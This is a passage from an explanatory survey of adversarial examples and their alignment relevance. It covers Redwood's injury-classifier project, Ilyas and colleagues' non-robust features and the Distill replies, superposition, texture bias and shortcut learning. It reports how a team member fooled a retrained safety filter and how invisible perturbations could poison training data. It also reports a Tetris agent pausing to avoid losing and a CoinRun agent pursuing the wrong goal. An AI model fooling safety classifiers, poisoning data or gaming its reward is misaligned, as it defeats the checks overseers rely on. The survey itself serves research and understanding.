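| Estimated share of filtered sentences with an injury | 0.003% | 0.002% |

Adversarial training therefore doubled the work of finding a failure but made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, since the difference in the last row is much smaller than the margins of error. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences contained an injury. The improvement came almost entirely from a strict cut-off, which rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above roughly 0.2%. The cut-off also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet people liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. This supports Christiano's assumption that a system can keep a wide safety margin without losing much, at least when it can try again.

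But the aim had been a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and 0.003% is about 30 injuries per million sentences. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the software and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The retrained classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass the filter.

Redwood later wrote that the project had fallen well short of its target and that the tone of its original announcement had been too positive. But it did not think the project had shown that the approach fails. The classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks. Even with the cut-off raised to 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out passages from the last round harmless, though most contained injuries. The contractors' examples were mostly borderline, and the team had updated the classifier only once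 during the last round. The team also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising the attacks' distinctive style.

The project is thus a poor test of what would happen with "enough" capacity. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but to face the same kind of problem, because even the best models of the time misunderstood many things that people understand. Most of the failures were also benign mistakes that a model doing its best to prevent injuries could have made. Redwood concluded that later projects should use tasks in which only a capable model can cause the catastrophe, since a model that capable should also be able to avoid it.

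### Davis's 2024 assessment and a reply

In 2024, Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* leaned towards Christiano, though Davis warned that it may be too early to call and described his own eyes as "inexpert". His main evidence was a study in which changes designed to fool adversarially trained classifiers also altered people's judgments. He also noted that attacks on Mądry and colleagues' robust digit classifier tended to make changes a person would understand, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. Davis took such results as a clue that better methods, perhaps using more computing power, could remove adversarial examples without a new approach to building AI. But both results involve limited changes to existing pictures, so they support Christiano's prediction about perturbations but do not settle Yudkowsky's claim about everything a powerful search could find.

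In the first comment below the essay, a reader argued that adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms", for example by making a model pay less attention to particular features. Redwood had a similar worry about the telltale style of its attacks. The commenter also saw two obstacles to using the method on a system that judges how good a situation is. First, developers have to specify what the attacker may do, and a superintelligent system trying to optimise the world might be able to do anything. Second, they need correct labels. Researchers assume that a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, but they have no such rule for the value of an unfamiliar situation. Asking people every time would be slow, and adversarial examples may fool people too. Under Christiano's plan, the group of assistants would supply the labels, which works only if the group judges unfamiliar situations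 reliably.

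## The 2019 experiment that trained a classifier on mislabelled images

Whether adversarial training fixes the underlying problem depends on what causes adversarial examples. Before 2019, most explanations treated them as mistakes that a better model would not make. Ilyas and colleagues then trained classifiers on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. The classifiers still did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. This is the main evidence that adversarial examples can come from useful signals in the data, which fits the general reading but not the narrow one.

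### Earlier explanations

One explanation for adversarial examples was overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training set that do not hold for new data. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed in 2016 that the boundary between two classes can extend beyond the region that natural pictures occupy and run very close to it. The model then classifies natural pictures correctly, but a small change can move a picture out of that region and across the boundary. The remedy would be regularisation, a set of standard methods that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely.

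Ludwig Schmidt and others suggested that robustness simply takes more data. In the theoretical case they studied, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and the square root of that is about 55.

A third group of papers attributed adversarial examples to geometry. One of them, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) by Justin Gilmer and others, reported the experiment with two concentric spheres. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a tiny set of errors can lie close to most points. Suppose a classifier sorts points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and errs only on points whose first coordinate exceeds 0.134. The first coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√500, or 0.045, so the errors lie three standard deviations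 out and make up about 0.13% of all points. Yet half of all points have a first coordinate above zero, which puts them within about 0.134 of an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million would raise the distance to an error only to about 0.21.

On all three accounts, ordinary progress should help, because researchers already work towards less overfitting, more data and fewer errors. But some geometric results showed that, for certain kinds of data, every possible decision boundary lies close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust. Ilyas and colleagues objected that people had already trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets, so such a barrier could not fully explain what happens in practice.

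Overfitting also did not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that hastily written programs would be unlikely to share the same bugs.

### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues' formulas make the idea of a non-robust feature exact. With each feature *f* scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, a feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

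$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

and robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of changes the attacker may make to *x*, and "inf" is the lowest value any of those changes can produce. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second even with γ set to zero, which means that under attack it points, on average, to the wrong class.

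A toy example shows how a feature can be both very useful and easy to reverse. Suppose an input consists of 100 random numbers, each averaging 0.2 in the direction of the true class with a standard deviation of 1. One number alone gives the right class only 57.9% of the time. The sum of all 100 averages 20 in the right direction with a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls more than two standard deviations below its average. A classifier that uses the sum is therefore right 97.7% of the time.

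An attacker now shifts every number by 0.4 away from the true class. This shift is well within each number's normal variation, but it moves the averages from 0.2 to −0.2 and the sum from 20 to −20, so the classifier is right 2.3% of the time. After scaling, the sum's usefulness falls from about 0.89 to about −0.89.

Adding one strong signal shows why training leads a classifier to use the weak ones. Suppose a further number averages 3 in the right direction, also with a standard deviation of 1. Alone, it is right 99.87% of the time, or 99.5% after a shift of 0.4 in the wrong direction. The most accurate classifier combines it with the 100 weak signals, weighting each number in proportion to its average. This cuts the error rate from about 13 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000, but accuracy drops to 85% when an attack shifts every number by 0.4. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered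 data, so it favours the combination.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Gabriel Goh, a researcher at OpenAI, found something similar in real pictures. Goh looked at simple linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Individually, the fragile features were also nearly useless, but adding many of them together produced a feature that was useful and still fragile.

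Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does to such features in a simple case, where the data for each class follow a bell curve. An ordinary classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, σ. A very consistent measurement therefore gets a large weight even if the gap between the classes is tiny. For small budgets, adversarial training acts as though the variance were

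$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4}}$$

where λ gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. If 1/λ is 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, which hardly matters. A variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, so the classifier gives that measurement about a fourteenth of its former weight. Adversarial training thus makes the classifier largely ignore evidence that is reliable on ordinary data but easy to reverse.

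### Removing non-robust features from the training pictures

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, even ordinary training on images without them should produce a network that is harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues could not pick out these features by hand, so they used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

For each training picture *x*, they took another picture at random and altered it in 1,000 small steps until the robust network responded to it almost as it did to *x*:

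$$\min_{x_r}\; \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

Here *g* gives the numbers in the network's last layer before it chooses a label. The researchers then gave the altered picture *x*ᵣ the label of *x*. The random starting picture had nothing to do with that label, so only the features that the robust network relied on should still help to predict the label. As a control, the researchers made a second set in the same way, using an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

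They then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures. They limited the attacker's changes to each picture by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly across the picture, changes each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps.

| Training | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 | Attack up to 0.5 |
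|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the "robustified" pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robustified pictures was far more robust than an ordinary one, although only the pictures had changed. This rules out the claim that a standard part of the training method, such as the type of network, makes models vulnerable regardless of the data. Networks with other designs gave the same result, so the pictures did not merely encode the first network's parameters.

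The new network gained some robustness but was still much less robust than the one used as a filter, and it lost almost ten points of ordinary accuracy. Some of the shortfall came from the difference between robustified and ordinary pictures. Against attacks of up to 0.25, the network correctly classified 62.49% of unseen robustified pictures, compared with about 48% of ordinary ones. The method also needs a robust network to begin with, so it cannot replace adversarial training.

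### Training on labels that look wrong

The better-known experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. It had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a target label for each training picture.
3. Alter the picture slightly, by a distance of at most 0.5, so that the network gives it the target label.
4. Put the altered picture into a new training set under the target label.
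5. Train a new network on that set alone, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

A typical item in the new set is a clear photograph of a dog labelled "frog", in which only the added perturbation matches the label. A person trained on such a set would learn either nothing or the wrong names.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target labels in two ways. In the random version, each picture got a random label, so its visible content carried almost no information about the label. In the fixed version, each class got the label of the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". The visible content then predicted the new label perfectly, and a network that relied on it would get nearly every test picture wrong. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs sorted into nine groups.

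| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | about 11% |

The second network learned something that helped it classify new pictures, so at least some of the perturbations contained patterns that really do go with the target class. If the perturbations had only exploited accidents of the first network's training, the second network would have learned those accidents, which would not have helped it with new pictures. A picture of a dog altered to be classified as a frog therefore contained traces of the patterns the first network used to recognise frogs.

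The fixed version also shows what a network learns when the two kinds of evidence conflict. The CIFAR-10 network scored 16.2% when tested against the shifted labels, which counted dogs as "frogs", so the faint patterns influenced it more than the visible content did. When Ilyas and colleagues made the set with a robust network instead, accuracy was 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. A robust network does not rely on patterns that a small change can add, so the set contained little to learn except the visible content.

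The researchers also trained five types of network on the fixed-label set. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the types that had learned most from this set. This fits the idea that an adversarial example transfers from one network to another when both have learned the same fragile features.

### The exchange in Distill

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that none of the commenters' attempts to replicate the experiments failed. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each independently rebuilt the experiment with mislabelled images and found that it worked.

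Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten more networks for the same task and searched for changes that would fool the target network while leaving the other ten correct. In symbols, the search minimised

$$L(f,\, x+\delta,\, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,\, x+\delta,\, y)\big]$$

where *f* is the target network, *t* the wrong label, *y* the right one and *fᵢ* one of the ten others. The second term penalises any change that looks like real evidence for the wrong class, because such a change would mislead the other networks too. The table compares this search with the standard attack, using the customary limit of 8/255 per pixel value.

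| Measure | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the fixed-label set, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after training on the fixed-label set, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, as a person would. Nakkiran concluded that standard attacks find features, but that bugs are also abundant.

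A second demonstration used data with no fragile features. The pictures were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier can tell them apart even if an attacker changes every pixel by nearly half the distance from black to white. But when a standard network was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change about a hundredth as large flipped its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so overfitting caused the vulnerability.

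Engstrom and colleagues, the same six researchers as Ilyas and colleagues, replied that they had not meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the bugs would leave other adversarial examples in place. This is true even if some adversarial examples are bugs. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthened the link between useful features and transfer, since those examples did not fool other networks and other networks learned nothing from them.

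They also pointed to their finding that networks trained on the fixed-label set follow the faint patterns more than the visible content. Nakkiran's figures for the standard attack support this only in part. With a limit on Euclidean distance, the new network did slightly better on correct labels than on shifted ones (33.2% against 27.3%), but with a limit on the change to each pixel value, it did much worse on correct labels. Whether a network follows the faint patterns or the visible content more seems to depend on the attack.

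Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, it is possible to construct a fragile one that gives the same answers on all natural data, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. Goh built an example by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows this but argued that their experiment rules out such mixtures as an explanation for its results. In the fixed-label set, an attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture. The useful part would still match the original class, so a network would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail the test.

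Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the mislabelled pictures contained faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by only 0.1. No attack can reverse its sign, so it is robust. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is at first unrelated to them, but the attack moves it 0.1 towards the assigned label in every picture. A network could learn from the small correlation this creates. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label set using only provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is a lower bound on the leakage, because a more complex classifier might find more.

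Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues got 88% on Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, and guessing gives 10%, so leaked features could explain more of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. On the fixed-label set, the same test gave 6.81%, below chance, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had created the fixed-label set largely because of this concern. With fixed labels, a robust feature always points to the wrong answer, and a small perturbation cannot reverse that.

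Eric Wallace argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that the perturbations were unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it got about 63% of test pictures right, and had it label the training pictures. Wallace then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first had mislabelled, unaltered and with their wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. In another experiment, a network that could read handwritten digits sorted photographs of clothing into the ten digits, labelling one dress an "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing photographs with those labels, then read real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

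Wallace interpreted these results as distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its answers. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about what it has learned. Engstrom and colleagues agreed but did not consider this a rival explanation. A half-trained network might label a horse "frog" because of its green background. A second network trained on that label would learn that green suggests a frog, which is often true. If the first network's errors had come from useless features, copying them would not have helped on new pictures. They added that a trained network had also labelled Nakkiran's set. That set taught the new network almost nothing about the correct classes, so consistent labels are not enough.

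Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer accepted the result but thought it wasn't new. Researchers who study distribution shift already accepted that models fail because they rely on superficial correlations, and adversarial examples were one instance of this. Hendrycks and Gilmer pointed to networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail in pictures that look plain grey to people. They also warned that adversarial training can replace one superficial correlation with another. It makes networks more resistant to small pixel changes, but in one test it reduced accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%.

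Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the broader view of robustness but disagreed about what researchers had believed. They wrote that most had seen sensitivity to noise as a shortcoming of the models, and that this view was even more common among those who studied adversarial examples.

The thesis that remained after the exchange was narrower than the paper's title suggests. Adversarial examples can arise from reversing features that help to classify ordinary pictures, so removing bugs will not be enough to prevent them. Engstrom and colleagues said they were not making the stronger claims that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that they come only from the dataset. Some kinds of network might never learn the fragile features that a dataset contains.

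### Knowledge or artefact

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the exchange, was more confident in the original conclusion than the researchers who had reached it. He accepted that overfitting can produce adversarial examples, but expected it to matter less with large, varied datasets. He thought the examples would persist because models use features that people do not. On Wallace's objection, Shah thought distillation from wrong labels probably works because the labels push the new model towards the same features as the old one.

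If such features really do predict the label, people may be missing something. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) connects this possibility with a puzzle from another philosopher, Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet everyone expects emeralds to be green after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that this gives no reason to think people notice every useful similarity. A neural network has a different history and might find others, some of which might help with tasks such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

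But a pattern can be useful without being a property of the thing in the picture. Buckner adds a third category, the artefact, to the usual choice between signal and noise. A viewer can use a lens flare to work out where the light was and how strong it was, but the flare comes partly from the camera, and someone who took it for an object in the scene would be wrong. However, a pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in one another's feathers where people see a uniform dark colour.

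Buckner suggests two ways to test whether a feature is real or an artefact. The first is to check whether very different methods find the same feature, since an artefact of one method is unlikely to appear in the others. The second is to change the feature, since changing a real property should have effects that changing an artefact would not.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect carried out the first test. They used the filtering method to build training sets of robust and non-robust features, then trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three were self-supervised, in which the network learns from unlabelled pictures by matching two versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then used labels to train only a simple linear classifier on top of what each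 network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Guessing would give a little over 0.1. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different types of network trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even if they were the same type. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

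The result limits how far the original finding extends, but it does not show that the features are uninformative, since ordinary training had already shown that they predict labels on new pictures. Most of what is visible in each picture in these sets comes from a random starting image, so a network that learns without labels may miss the faint pattern because nothing marks it as important. By Buckner's test, the features look more like artefacts than they did in 2019, though the question remains open.

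Li and colleagues also re-tested the robustified pictures with AutoAttack. With a limit of 0.5 on Euclidean distance, an ordinary network trained on such pictures kept about 19% accuracy, not far below the original 21.85%. With a limit of 4/255 on each pixel value, it kept about 12% in one test. The second limit can allow a larger overall change, since changing every value by 4/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 0.87. Among networks trained in all four ways, the worst kept 0.23%. The pictures give a network some robustness when it trains with labels, but almost none when it trains in other ways. Li and colleagues suspect that the vulnerability comes partly from the model and not only from the data.

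### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. With two numbers, that space is a plane, which has room for two perpendicular directions that don't interfere. Five features can share the plane if spaced evenly around a circle, but neighbours are then 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, the cosine of that angle. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works well when only a few features are active at a time, because the interference stays small and the network can learn to filter it out.

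An attacker can make the interference large. If a target feature overlaps with *m* others by amounts ε₁ to ε*ₘ*, and the attacker raises each of those by δ₁ to δ*ₘ*, the target appears to rise by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta_i\,\epsilon_i$$

If 80 features each overlap by 0.1, raising each one by 0.05 adds 0.005 per feature and 0.4 in total. This is the same arithmetic as in Goodfellow's linear account, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels, and an attacker can repeat it at every layer.

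Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the idea in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when each is active less often. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features sit in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, features interfered with each other about twice as much in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

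Nobody can directly measure or adjust superposition in a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it indirectly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild the classifier's internal activity from a small number of features, and assumed that more superposition makes this harder. The autoencoders did better on versions of ResNet18 that had gone through stronger adversarial training. Pictures altered by a many-step attack activated about 351 features in the last layer, compared with 126 for clean pictures and 128 for pictures altered by a one-step attack.

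Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the vulnerability in real networks comes from superposition, or rule out other causes. The ResNet18 result also fits Ilyas and colleagues' account. If adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. Separating the two explanations would require changing superposition in a real network without changing which features it uses.

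Gorton and Lewis propose that an adversarial change activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target, so a new network trained on the mislabelled images can learn something from it. They do not explain the robustified pictures. If superposition is the main cause, a robust network can store fewer features, because it has to store them without interference. A larger network would have more room, which leaves some hope for the narrow reading, but ordinary training would still reward filling the extra room with more features.

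### Why "not a bug" does not mean "dangerous"

In this debate, calling a feature "not a bug" means it helps predict labels on new data of the same kind. Whether relying on it is dangerous depends on what the model controls and whether anything makes its inputs differ from that kind of data. For example, a program that sorts holiday photographs by a pattern people can't see may work well for years.

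Conversely, a bug can be just as dangerous as a useful feature. Other networks learned nothing from Nakkiran's examples, but the examples fooled their target 98.6% of the time. An attacker who can inspect a model can exploit either type of error, and so can a system that is learning to maximise the score of one particular reward model.

The distinction matters more when the attacker cannot inspect the model. Errors that come from useful features tend to transfer between models, so the attacker can prepare them on a substitute model. Li and colleagues found that errors transferred poorly between models trained by different methods, which suggests that a group of such models would be harder to fool.

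Useful features also create a risk during training. Nakkiran observed that someone able to alter every training picture invisibly could reverse the mislabelled experiment, leaving all the labels correct but making the finished network give a wrong class of the attacker's choice. A person checking the training set would see nothing wrong. Going by Ilyas and colleagues' figures, the attack would work on 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

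For alignment, the experiment matters most directly to attempts to understand what a model is doing. Ilyas and colleagues argue that while a model relies on features people cannot recognise, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful and easy to understand. Some interpretability methods adjust an explanation until it looks sensible, for instance by favouring smooth shapes over speckle, which may hide patterns the model depends on. Ilyas and colleagues therefore think that people have to build their assumptions about which features matter into the training, instead of adding them to the explanation afterwards.

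## Texture, shape and shortcut learning

The features in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment were mostly too faint for people to see. A group led by researchers at the University of Tübingen found that image classifiers also use visible features differently from people. When shown an image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people still called it a cat, but a standard network classified it as an elephant. Members of the group later argued that this reliance on texture, adversarial examples and the exploitation of badly designed rewards are all symptoms of one problem, which they called shortcut learning. If they were right, the failures of image classifiers would be good evidence about how AI agents fail, which would favour the general reading.

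### One object's shape with another's texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) describe the experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. CNNs (convolutional neural networks) were then the standard image classifiers. The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An animal's texture was typically a close-up of its skin or fur, and a bottle's was a crowd of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, then made 1,280 combinations using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another.

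Ten people saw each combination for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, having been told that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same pictures. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the shape, among those that name either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

For example, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested a version of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. The model named the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%. Shape bias excludes the other 40% of answers, which named neither, so it was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

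In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Another group of people, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still often named the shape.

To find out whether the bias came from the network or from its training pictures, the researchers redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, but classifying ordinary photographs required little use of it. Even a network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary pictures, but for only 10.0% of redrawn ones.

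### Rules that pass the usual test

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) extended the argument about texture to other features. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the objects by position rather than appearance, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when stars and moons could appear anywhere.

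The paper sorts the rules a network might learn into four nested sets, each containing the next:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Call it a star if any pixel is white" fails even on the training pictures, because moons are white too.
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these are overfitted and fail on new pictures of the same kind.
3. Rules that also work on new pictures of the same kind. Location works here, and so does counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
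4. The intended rule, which is to use shape. It still works when the objects move or change size.

A shortcut belongs to the third set but not the fourth. Ordinary test data cannot reveal it, because every rule in the third set passes that test. Which rule a network learns depends on which is easiest for it, and that depends on the architecture, the data, the loss and the training method. A convolutional network would not have learned the location rule, because its design makes location hard to use.

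Geirhos and colleagues describe many other cases of shortcut learning. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did badly on scans from other hospitals. Rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze were really smelling the paint. An algorithm meant to learn Tetris learned to pause the game to avoid losing. Geirhos and colleagues also include adversarial examples, citing Ilyas and colleagues, but say only that they are "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning.

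The definition of a shortcut is so broad that it is easier to claim a common cause than to test for one. Any classifier that does well on ordinary pictures but badly under attack has, by definition, learned something other than the intended rule. Calling what it learned a shortcut does not show that it arises in the same way as a preference for texture, or that the same remedy would work. The claim of a common cause is more informative if understanding one of these failures helps to predict or fix another.

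### Grass, cows and a paused game

The paper's best-known example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. If nearly every cow in the training set is on grass, a rule that detects grass scores almost as well as one that detects cows. The Tetris algorithm has a similar problem, because pausing the game scores at least as well as playing skilfully if the reward depends on not losing. In both cases the stated objective does not single out the solution people intended.

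The classifier's wrong answer for the cow on the beach counts as an error under the measure used to train it, so adding such pictures to the training set would penalize the grass rule. Pausing the Tetris game, by contrast, counts as a success in training, and more training on the same reward would reinforce it. More varied data may therefore fix the classifier, whereas the Tetris algorithm needs a different reward.

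Classifiers and agents also differ in whether they search for ways to score well. A classifier labels the pictures it is given and does not seek out ones where a shortcut would work. Training searches only over its parameters, and the training pictures stay the same whatever it does. An agent's actions determine what it sees next and therefore what it learns from. It can come across loopholes its designers did not foresee, and a more capable agent may find more of them. Experiments on a classifier's shortcuts do not measure how readily an agent finds such loopholes.

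A classifier's shortcuts matter more directly when another system searches for inputs that the classifier scores highly. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled an empty, hilly landscape "a herd of grazing sheep". If an image generator were rewarded whenever that network applied the label "sheep", it could succeed by drawing empty green hills. Goodfellow's argument about reward maximisers is the same, except that it involves invisible noise rather than a visible shortcut.

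### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun, a simple video game, provides a case between the cow classifier and the Tetris algorithm. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place.

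The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* as a baseline for their proprietary algorithm. Their ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The agent's lead of less than four percentage points could come entirely from being better at staying alive.

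Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent was pursuing by making the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. A separate part of the system, called the critic, estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. Its estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

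Two other games produced related results. In a maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. In the other game, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training, chests were twice as common as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were now useless.

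Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. These results give some support to the narrow reading, on which better data can fix such failures, but the designers already knew which coincidence to break. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze with the goal always near one corner, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until training placed the goal over quite a large area.

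The word "goal" describes the agent's behaviour, not anything the researchers found inside it. Under their formal definition, an agent is goal-directed if its path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by a simple reaction to its surroundings. The researchers applied it only to scripted paths on a small grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered until it met a memorised route. They did not calculate this for CoinRun, and they say that their work does not show an agent that has learned to search on its own for ways to achieve a goal. A reflex to move right, combined with skill at jumping, would explain the agent's behaviour in CoinRun.

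| | Cow classifier | CoinRun agent | Tetris algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended solution | Detect grass | Move right | Pause the game |
| Score when the failure appears | Low | Low | High |
| Chooses actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likely remedy | Cows in other places | Coins in other places | A different reward |

CoinRun shows that an agent can competently follow a shortcut even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. That makes the agent closer than any image classifier to being "misaligned" in the strongest sense. Its behavior is not specification gaming, because it loses reward by running past the coin. It also wasn't the result of an attack, since no one searched for the coin positions that would do the most harm.

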